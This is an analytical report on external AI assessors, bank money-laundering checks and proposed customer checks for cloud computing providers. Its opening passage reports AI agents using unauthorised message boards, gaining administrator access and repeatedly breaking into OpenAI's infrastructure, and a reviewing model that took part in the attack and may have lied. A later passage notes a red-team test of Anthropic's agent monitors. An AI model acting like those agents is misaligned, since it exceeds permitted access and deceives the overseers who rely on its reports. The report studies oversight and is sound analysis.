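METR checked the data it received from OpenAI. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted in a draft that this set had gaps, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. To test whether these were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The test was sensible, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages before OpenAI copied them.

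METR could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the agreed dates left out both.

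There was so much text that METR had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied.

The question about a wider pattern was probably the most important one left out. California's investigators, who had subpoenas and did not need OpenAI to agree to their questions, later obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control.

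### How far the bank-examiner comparison holds

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. US law lets bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question people under oath, and makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct them. Their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives. METR has none of these powers. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

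The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and METR differ less in financial independence than one might expect. The OCC, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and receives no money from Congress, but a bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a report. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses and says it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its weakness is that it depends on access, which Anthropic can withdraw and donors cannot replace.

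METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner. It can publish its conclusions and say when redactions affected them, while bank examination reports are confidential and even the bank is not allowed to release them.

Legal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. In terms of the deterrence condition, *d* was high for the bank and *a* was low. Embedding METR at Anthropic also raises *d*, but *a* still depends on the company's managers and whoever reads the reports.

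### Goodwill now or powers later

Refusing payment does not solve two problems that METR has acknowledged. The first is that it depends on good relations with the companies. A footnote to the July investigation says METR's staff knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This affected judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Gyges points out the second problem, strong social ties between some METR staff and employees of AI companies, which would disqualify many accountants from auditing a client.

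Supporters reply that waiting for an assessor with legal powers would mean learning nothing in the meantime. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders therefore have to be present while a company is training and testing, which American law does not yet require. Evaluators who have done this work will also know what a law should let them ask for. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if their findings have little effect on real decisions.

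This is a good reason for METR and Apollo to accept the invitations, but legislators shouldn't treat it as a reason to wait, because a company has most to gain from ending voluntary access when the findings are worst. A law could address this while keeping the same assessors, for instance by barring developers from removing them before they publish.

### What companies changed afterwards

The clearest changes so far are repairs. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR (2026) reports that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities, some of which are now patched. The test plausibly led to the patches, since each one fixes a specific flaw that the tester had just reported. The result was also fairly comfortable for Anthropic, because none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in its published risk report.

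Openness has sometimes encouraged further disclosure. OpenAI provided fuller data after METR described the gaps, and Altman made his pledge after Amodei made one. Companies also published new information when the Stanford researchers asked for it in 2024. Competition for reputation probably helped in each case, but Meta's and Mistral's scores suggest that such gains can disappear quickly.

Bigger decisions, such as a delayed release or a rewritten framework, are much harder to credit to an assessor. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments after July, but the attack alone was enough reason to do so, and METR's agreement did not cover the fixes. A company may also postpone a model for commercial reasons and describe the delay as caution. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what managers had planned before they read the assessor's findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security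 Committee, which receives the unredacted reports, could provide some of that evidence by publishing how the company responded to each finding.

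## Customer checks by banks

Anthropic likened METR's staff to bank examiners, who inspect, among other things, how closely a bank monitors its customers. Banks monitor customers to stop money laundering, which means disguising the origin of criminal money so that its owner can spend it safely. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces the system to the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards and publicly lists countries that fall short. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States extended the system to terrorist financing and made banks look into their customers more closely.

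### From a new account to a secret report

A bank first establishes who the customer is. In the United States, a person gives a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and the bank verifies them against documents or databases. A company must also name the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The bank then judges how risky the customer is. A business that handles a lot of cash gets more attention than a retired teacher with a savings account. FATF's standards also call for closer checks on "politically exposed persons", such as ministers, judges and their families, so in this respect scrutiny does increase with power.

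Software then monitors the account. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), it flags unusual transactions, a compliance officer reviews each alert, and the bank notifies the authorities if it can't find an innocent explanation. In the United States, the bank sends this notice, called a suspicious activity report, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), banks must generally file one for a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and they also report every cash deposit above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious.

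Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row. Each deposit is below the limit for an automatic report, but criminals often split large sums to stay under that limit, and doing so to avoid a report is itself a crime. The bank's software may therefore flag the deposits. A compliance officer could see that the restaurant usually takes about $9,500 a day and close the alert, or decide that filing a report is safer. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says that over 98 per cent of alerts can be false positives.

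If the bank files a report, the law forbids it to tell the owner, and the owner cannot successfully sue it for filing. This secrecy stops suspects from moving their money, but innocent people cannot correct a mistake they don't know about. A report does not freeze any money, and banks can process a transaction they have flagged and keep the fee, as BuzzFeed News reported after a 2020 leak of such reports.

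### What investigators do with the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in one year. According to Judge and Kashyap, businesses filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996. They could not tell how much of the later growth came from more fraud, better detection or banks filing reports to protect themselves.

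Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed in FinCEN's main database, GAO found. One reason banks file more reports than investigators use is that the Treasury has not raised the $10,000 threshold since setting it in the 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer cash reports each year since 2014, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury was preparing a wider overhaul of the rules in 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

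There is no official figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that anyone uses. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports are useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. BuzzFeed's sources said nobody reads most reports. FinCEN counts almost 64 million searches of its data in the 2025 fiscal year, but a search can find nothing.

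The tax authority's criminal investigators keep better records. In the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened had at least one bank report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent began with a report. The first figure overstates how useful the reports are, because anyone who runs a cash business will have cash reports on file. Even so, the reports seem to help investigators build a case against someone they already suspect far more often than they reveal a new suspect.

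More suspicious transaction reports do not clearly lead to more money-laundering convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) examined 28 EU countries in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* Between 2006 and 2014, the number of reports per head rose by almost 240 per cent in the average country. Countries with more reports convicted more launderers in later years, but the link became statistically insignificant once the researchers allowed for trends common to all countries. Money-laundering convictions are an incomplete measure of the reports' usefulness, since a report may help solve a drug or tax case instead.

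The economist Előd Takáts proposed an explanation in 2011. In his model, a bank that fears a large fine for missing a criminal will report almost anything, and the useful reports get lost among the rest. Compliance officers told Jensen and colleagues that they call such filings "defensive reports". A needless report causes the bank little trouble, because the authorities have to read it and the customer never finds out.

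### A hundred dollars to recover one

The best-known estimate of what the system achieves comes from the researcher Ronald Pol, whose *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts its impact on criminal finances at less than 0.1 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind it. Pol divides the roughly $3 billion that authorities recover each year by the roughly $3 trillion that criminals earn, and compares the recovered money with what banks and other businesses spend on compliance:

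$3 billion ÷ $3,000 billion = 0.1 per cent

$300 billion ÷ $3 billion = $100 spent for each dollar recovered

The $3 trillion is close to the UN's estimate that crime earns up to 3.6 per cent of world output. Pol warns that the data are poor and his findings cannot be definitive, and the result depends heavily on the recovery rate. A 2011 UN estimate cited by Judge and Kashyap put that rate at 0.2 per cent, which would halve the cost to $50 per dollar recovered. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* that 98.9 per cent of criminal profits there escape confiscation. If authorities worldwide recovered the other 1.1 per cent, they would collect $33 billion at a cost of about $9 per dollar. Even $9 would be a bad bargain if recovering money were the only purpose.

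### Whether the checks deter crime

The main objection to Pol's calculation is that it leaves out deterrence. If the checks scared every criminal away from crime, the authorities would recover nothing, and the system would look like a complete failure by Pol's measure. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the checks also act as a tax on crime by forcing criminals to avoid banks. It cites records that Dutch police seized from six cash-smuggling operations. Moving a typical package of €300,000 from the Netherlands to Colombia cost 10 to 15 per cent of its value, including about 3 per cent to swap small notes for €500 ones and 2 to 3 per cent for the courier. A bank transfer would have cost perhaps 0.5 per cent.

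If criminals paid an extra 10 per cent on all $3 trillion, the tax would come to $300 billion, which matches Pol's estimate of the cost of compliance. But many criminals spend their cash directly or find a bank that asks few questions. One reader of the blog objected that six cases cannot show what most traffickers do, and another objected that the smuggling fees go to other criminals.

*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) gives better evidence. FATF schedules its inspections of countries years in advance, and countries tighten their rules mostly in the three years after an inspection. The paper therefore compares recently inspected countries with those still waiting. Inspected countries detected 31 per cent more money laundering, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over four years. The researchers caution that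 crime data are noisy and four years may be too short. Cross-border trade fell by about 4 per cent, but foreign investment rose by 8 per cent.

A study of Colombia found that stricter enforcement led criminals to deposit less money in banks, which then lent less to businesses that had nothing to do with crime. This suggests that the checks change where criminals put their money, though nobody has shown that they reduce crime. The most thorough recent review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder, but it does find that banks' reports help the police pursue criminal enterprises.

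### Asking for an anonymous company

A bank can verify a person's passport fairly easily, but some customers are shell companies, which exist on paper and may have no staff or business of their own. If nobody recorded who owns such a company, the bank's check will not identify the owner. FATF therefore expects the firms that set up these companies to demand certified proof of identity from their clients.

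Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms do so in *Global Shell Games*, published as a book in 2014. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms around the world and asked for a company while keeping their identity private. They varied the sender at random. Some claimed to come from a wealthy minor power with little corruption, others to work in government procurement in a corrupt country, and others to come from a country associated with terrorism and work for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Zimmerman gives the results in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*:

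| Sender | Emails | Offer, no documents | Offer, some documents | Offer, full documents | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms outside the US** | | | | | | |
| Low risk | 1,118 | 9% | 16% | 19% | 11% | 45% |
| Possible corruption | 429 | 9% | 14% | 15% | 8% | 54% |
| Possible terrorism | 425 | 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% | 58% |
| **US firms** | | | | | | |
| Low risk | 829 | 11% | 2% | 0.4% | 13% | 73% |
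| Possible corruption | 533 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 10% | 78% |
| Possible terrorism | 557 | 6% | 1% | 0.4% | 9% | 82% |

Nearly half of all replies did not require proper identification, and 22 per cent required none. Outside the United States, the possible corrupt official was as likely as the low-risk customer to get an offer that required no documents. Firms mostly left riskier senders unanswered instead of checking them more closely. Among the foreign firms that replied, 34 per cent required full documents from the low-risk sender, 33 per cent from the possible corrupt official and 37 per cent from the possible terrorist. Firms that did not reply may have been suspicious, but they may also have ignored the email for other reasons, and a real criminal could try another firm.

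Compliance was worst in the countries that had pressed hardest for the rules. Untraceable companies were about three times as hard to get in tax havens as in wealthy countries. Firms in poor countries were often stricter than those in rich ones, so cost is an unlikely excuse for poor compliance. Zimmerman attributes the difference to whether governments regulate and audit these firms, as tax havens had done under foreign pressure. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up across 176 countries, found the same ranking.

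### Closed accounts and blocked remittances

Banks can reduce their own risk by dropping customers who look suspicious or cost too much to check. UK banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017, according to a study by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. The figures come from the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which opposes the rules. Some of these customers were surely fraudsters, but banks often cannot explain why they closed an account over suspected crime, which makes it hard for an innocent customer to contest the decision.

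Losing a bank account is harder on people with few alternatives. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) names low-income people, immigrants and refugees as the worst affected, because banks pass on their compliance costs and turn more people away. Small companies that send migrants' earnings home have also lost their accounts. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the money that Somalis in the United States were sending to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that transferred it. Somalia had few working banks, and Somalis abroad were sending home about $1.3 billion a year. Whole countries can suffer too. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) gives the example of South Sudan, which has struggled to get international finance because it cannot meet FATF's standards.

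Many of the reports also concern people who send small sums. Between 2023 and 2025, US businesses filed 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling. According to FinCEN, about 97 per cent came from money services businesses such as transfer companies. GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* points out that the 3 per cent from banks covered about 61 per cent of the money. The average was therefore about $1.5 million for each bank report and at most $30,000 for each of the others. Smugglers do use transfer companies, so the reports are not necessarily misguided, but many of the people in them were probably just supporting relatives.

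Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and keeping financial services open to everyone. They think the present system is so inefficient that governments could improve all three before having to sacrifice one for another.

### When the bank stops watching

Each year from 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23 per cent of the banks they supervised, mostly for lesser violations, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). In a much worse case, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and failing to run a proper monitoring programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities.

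TD Bank left its transaction monitoring almost unchanged from 2014 to 2022 while holding down its compliance budget. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it did not monitor about 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion. Staff joked that the bank was convenient for criminals. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep its deposits moving.

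Regulators had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions. That fine, *L* in the deterrence condition, was evidently smaller than *G*, the money the bank saved on compliance and earned from the business. The 2024 penalties were much heavier, partly because a regulator also capped the assets of TD's US retail banks at $434 billion, which limits their growth. By then prosecutors had charged more than two dozen people over the schemes, including two bank insiders, but no senior executive.

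TD was unusual mainly because it pleaded guilty. Nazzari and Reuter report that almost every large US and western European bank has paid a fine for money laundering violations, and that in many cases the board of directors was involved. They also report that the fines have, if anything, raised banks' share prices. Investors may be relieved that a case is over, but such fines seem unlikely to make shareholders demand better monitoring.

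### An exemption for company owners

After years of criticism over anonymous companies, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them. About 32 million companies would have had to report. The register was open only to authorities and, with a customer's consent, to banks. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the Panama Papers, traces the law to the outcry over its reporting.

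The duty began in January 2024. Lawsuits interrupted it, and it lasted little more than a year for American companies. In March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against them, and FinCEN then exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they no longer had to name American owners.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare small businesses a burdensome regulation. The cost to each business was modest, since FinCEN had estimated about $85 for a simple first filing, but the complaint about fairness had some merit. The act already exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees and $5 million in revenue, so the filing duty fell mostly on smaller ones.

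Critics replied that shell companies are small by design, so an exemption for small companies also exempts them. A foreign official who wants to hide money can also avoid the remaining duty by forming the company in Delaware instead of abroad. In 2016 FATF had identified the lack of ownership information as a major gap in the US system, and the exemption largely reopened that gap.

Individual bank customers received no such relief. A person who opens a current account still has to prove their identity. Banks still have to ask company customers who owns them, but can no longer expect to check the answers against a register. Owners also gained privacy in Europe in 2022, when the EU's highest court struck down a requirement to open ownership registers to the general public. The court found that the requirement interfered too much with owners' private lives.

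### What AI companies and cloud providers could copy

An AI company or cloud provider could copy banks' identity checks with few changes, but customers could still use shell companies to hide their identity. Like a bank, it would have a conflict of interest, because a suspicious customer may be profitable. Users can break a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions or spread it over several accounts, much as criminals split deposits to stay under $10,000. If a law punished AI companies for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting an innocent one, they would have a strong incentive to report users on weak evidence to avoid punishment.

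Banks' monitoring of payments is harder for AI developers to copy. Every payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, so a bank can set a threshold and compare each payment with the customer's past ones. Prompts have no amount, and their purpose is often ambiguous, since a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning an attack. Computing power is more like money because providers bill for it by the hour, which helps explain why proposals for checks on cloud customers follow the banking model.

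Laundering normally begins after a crime has made money, so a bank's report that goes unread for a year can still help convict the criminal. Records of who used a model could also help investigators after an attack. But preventing the attack would require someone to pick out the right report in time, and bank reports have rarely started a case.

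## Customer checks on rented computing power

Cloud providers record how many hours each customer uses each chip, because they bill by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed using those records to find the few customers who might be training a dangerous model, and checking them much as banks check account holders. They wanted to give the US government early warning of sudden advances in AI, at home and abroad, and to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them.

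### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim suggested setting the scheme's threshold at the total number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, a level only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so any customer above the threshold could afford the added administrative cost. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations.

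A provider can estimate how much computing power a customer has used from the type of chip and the hours billed, without looking at the customer's code or data. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give the provider time to start the check. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, and most customers are far below or far above the threshold.

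The provider would record the company's registration details, directors and board members. For key staff and the company's real owners, it would take names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers, and check these details against government registers. It would ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer was renting it on to anyone else.

The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for example by being on a US sanctions list, having unexplained funding or wanting far more computing power than leading models need. Some of the suggested warning signs were much broader, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern". That sign could put a harmless start-up under suspicion because a professor in Beijing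 sits on its board.

Egan and Heim preferred these checks to tighter limits on chip sales because nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much computing power it is renting out and can cut it off at any time. They also opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would lose American providers business and encourage China to rely on its own chips.

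A provider's power to cut off a customer is limited, because a customer who finishes training can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. The provider therefore has to act during training, when it knows least about what the model can do. It can ask the customer what the model is for but has trouble checking the answer. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to hide a customer's data from the provider.

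Customers could also split a project among several accounts or providers, as people split cash deposits to avoid bank reports. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about such customers, although competition law might restrict this. They hoped the US register of company owners would help against shell companies, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from it.

### Providers as witnesses

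*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers: protecting models against theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying what customers say about themselves, and cutting off customers who break the rules. The paper compares providers to airlines, which already have to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some.

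Verification is the cloud provider's most important role in supporting disclosure duties. Duties under both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act depend on how many operations went into a model, and the developer counts them. A cloud provider's records can help check that count because the developer doesn't control them. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell from technical data whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one. But providers can't currently verify which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data.

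Customer checks work best when the provider and the developer are independent, but frontier developers often have ties to their providers. Google trains its models in its own data centres. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing power internal, but a company that keeps records on itself is still self-reporting.

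### What the thresholds mean in money

How many people a check affects depends almost entirely on the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would then take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and cost about $139 million. A customer who rents eight chips for a month gets about 8 × 10^21 operations, some 12,000 times less.

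| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time needed with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 990 years |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 99 years |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 10 years |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $139,000 | 1 year |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $14,000 | 5 weeks |

The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of Nvidia's stated top speed for its H200 chip, which is a realistic share for a large training run. Newer chips are more than twice as fast but also cost more to rent. Rental prices vary widely, and at $4 an hour every cost in the table would double. No ordinary user would come anywhere near 10^25 operations, let alone 10^26. A threshold of 10^23 would include university laboratories and small start-ups, and one of 10^22 would include a determined hobbyist.

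Regulators will face pressure to lower the thresholds. If a new method achieved the same capability with a hundredth of the operations, a regulator would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations to keep covering equally capable models, and a company could reach that with $1.4 million. Falling chip prices also bring the threshold within reach of smaller companies, even if it stays the same. A check designed for a few very large companies could therefore extend to thousands of smaller customers, even if no one intended it to.

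Thresholds stop being useful when a rule concerns the use of a finished model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes

2 × 100 billion × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 operations

or half a second on the chip above. A million such answers would still take 500,000 times fewer operations than the SB 53 threshold. Instructions for making a weapon take no more computing power than a recipe of the same length, so no threshold can separate them. A rule on use has to look at who is asking or what they ask, as with the June 2026 restriction on foreign users of Anthropic's models.

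### The draft rule of January 2024

The US government began working on cloud checks before Egan and Heim wrote. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia abused Microsoft's cloud services in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreigners who trained large models. In January 2024, the department published a draft rule covering both requirements.

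According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the proposed rule would have required cloud providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, and to identify the real owners of each account. If a foreign customer planned to train a large model, the provider would have had to report the expected computing power, the start and end dates, and information about the model and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. The rule would also have covered customers who came through resellers and let the government order a provider to close an account.

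A provider already knows a customer's address and computing use, but it would have had to ask the customer about model security and past breaches. That part of the report would have been a disclosure by the customer, passed on by a provider with little means of checking it.

The Commerce Department aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI reports, but his own 2021 order stayed in force.

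### Shenzhen University's cloud account

While the draft was under discussion, journalists identified some of the customers from public procurement records. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a Reuters story published by VOA in August 2024, drew on more than 50 tender documents in Chinese databases and reported that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that gave it access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not export to China.

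No provider had reported this, and none was required to. The Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable laws. It may not have known who the end user was, because the university had bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology.

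Egan and Heim's scheme would have missed the university too. At $2 an hour, the university's money would have bought 14,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^22 operations, which is about one five-thousandth of the SB 53 threshold. AWS probably charged more, so the real figure was probably lower. The 2024 draft rule might have led AWS to identify the university, but not to report it. One can reasonably reply that such a small purchase did not matter to anyone's security.

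In a larger case from the same records, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips in all. A Chinese computing centre won the contract, but Reuters could not establish which cloud provider's servers it used. The United States put the university on its export blacklist that May, partly over quantum technology that could help China's military.

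The journalists found these purchases only because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders. A private company that rented the same chips would have left no public record, so the 11 entities are weak evidence of how common the practice was. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon removed several promotional posts from its Chinese-language channels and added notes to dozens of others saying some services were not available in its China regions.

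### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an export rule that narrowed the department's old position on cloud access without dropping it. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the 132-page rule was issued without the usual consultation. The rule took effect three days after its release, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the government's new term for AI, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

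According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, and China is by far the most important for AI. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, so it covers a Chinese company's Paris subsidiary that rents chips in Malaysia.

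"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800:

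12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Renting that many would cost about $1.1 million a month at $2 an hour each. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share work as one.

TPP measures how fast the chips can work, whereas SB 53 counts the total operations a model has used. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The American rule therefore applies well below the frontier, though still far above any individual's use. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar speed, nearly three times the limit. The 4,000 older chips in the 2024 tender would total about 20 million TPP, so a foreign data centre would now need a licence to provide them.

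Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people in the listed countries own them directly or indirectly. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and this awareness can be inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so not asking is a poor defence. But asking may not be enough if, for example, a customer in Malaysia belongs to an anonymous company in Delaware.

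A data centre that starts serving such customers after the sale must then get a licence, even if it played no part in the original export. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users, are exempt. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but it could be difficult to police. Recommender systems can run on the same chips as chatbots, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy has to rely heavily on their own descriptions of what they are doing.

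The rule also requires a licence to sell advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. CyberScoop mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If so, the deals support Egan and Heim's warning that a seller loses control of a chip once it ships.

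By early December, it was too soon to judge how the department would enforce the rule. The department says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion, and it can blacklist the companies involved. In the deterrence condition, *L* is large, since a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. The chance of discovery is less certain, because the department must identify who is behind accounts on computers in other countries. Egan and Heim point out that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

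Companies may also challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "significant but contestable". It also may not be hard to get a licence. The department will judge each application on its merits, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already dropped its presumption against selling chips such as the H200 directly to China, subject to conditions.

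The rule does little to advance the safety aims of the 2023 proposal. An American or European company can rent 100,000 chips without anyone having to ask what it plans to do with them. The rule also seems not to cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States, since chips that never leave the country are not exported. The 2024 draft rule would have covered those customers.

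### Where customers could go instead

A customer that wants to avoid a check can split its work among providers. Training is hard to split because the chips have to exchange results constantly and work best close together in one cluster. Running a finished model is much easier to split, since each request can go to a different building. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators, and each operator might see a customer below the limit.

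Moving to another country is the more obvious way to avoid the checks. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The United States has an unusual advantage because its export rules apply to American chips abroad. Adding five countries in one rule suggests that it expects to keep adding more, which the commerce secretary can do.

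Large data centres are also hard to hide. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew enough power for a large training run in 2023, most of them owned by American companies. That is a small number to monitor compared with the world's bank branches, though it has certainly grown since then.

Some customers will stop renting American chips. They may buy Chinese ones, whose use the American government couldn't see, or find ways to train with less computing power. Egan and Heim wanted to avoid this by keeping Chinese customers on American clouds, where providers could at least see how much they used. The 2026 rule denies access but gives up some of that visibility. Whether this is a good trade depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve.

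### Privacy and sovereignty

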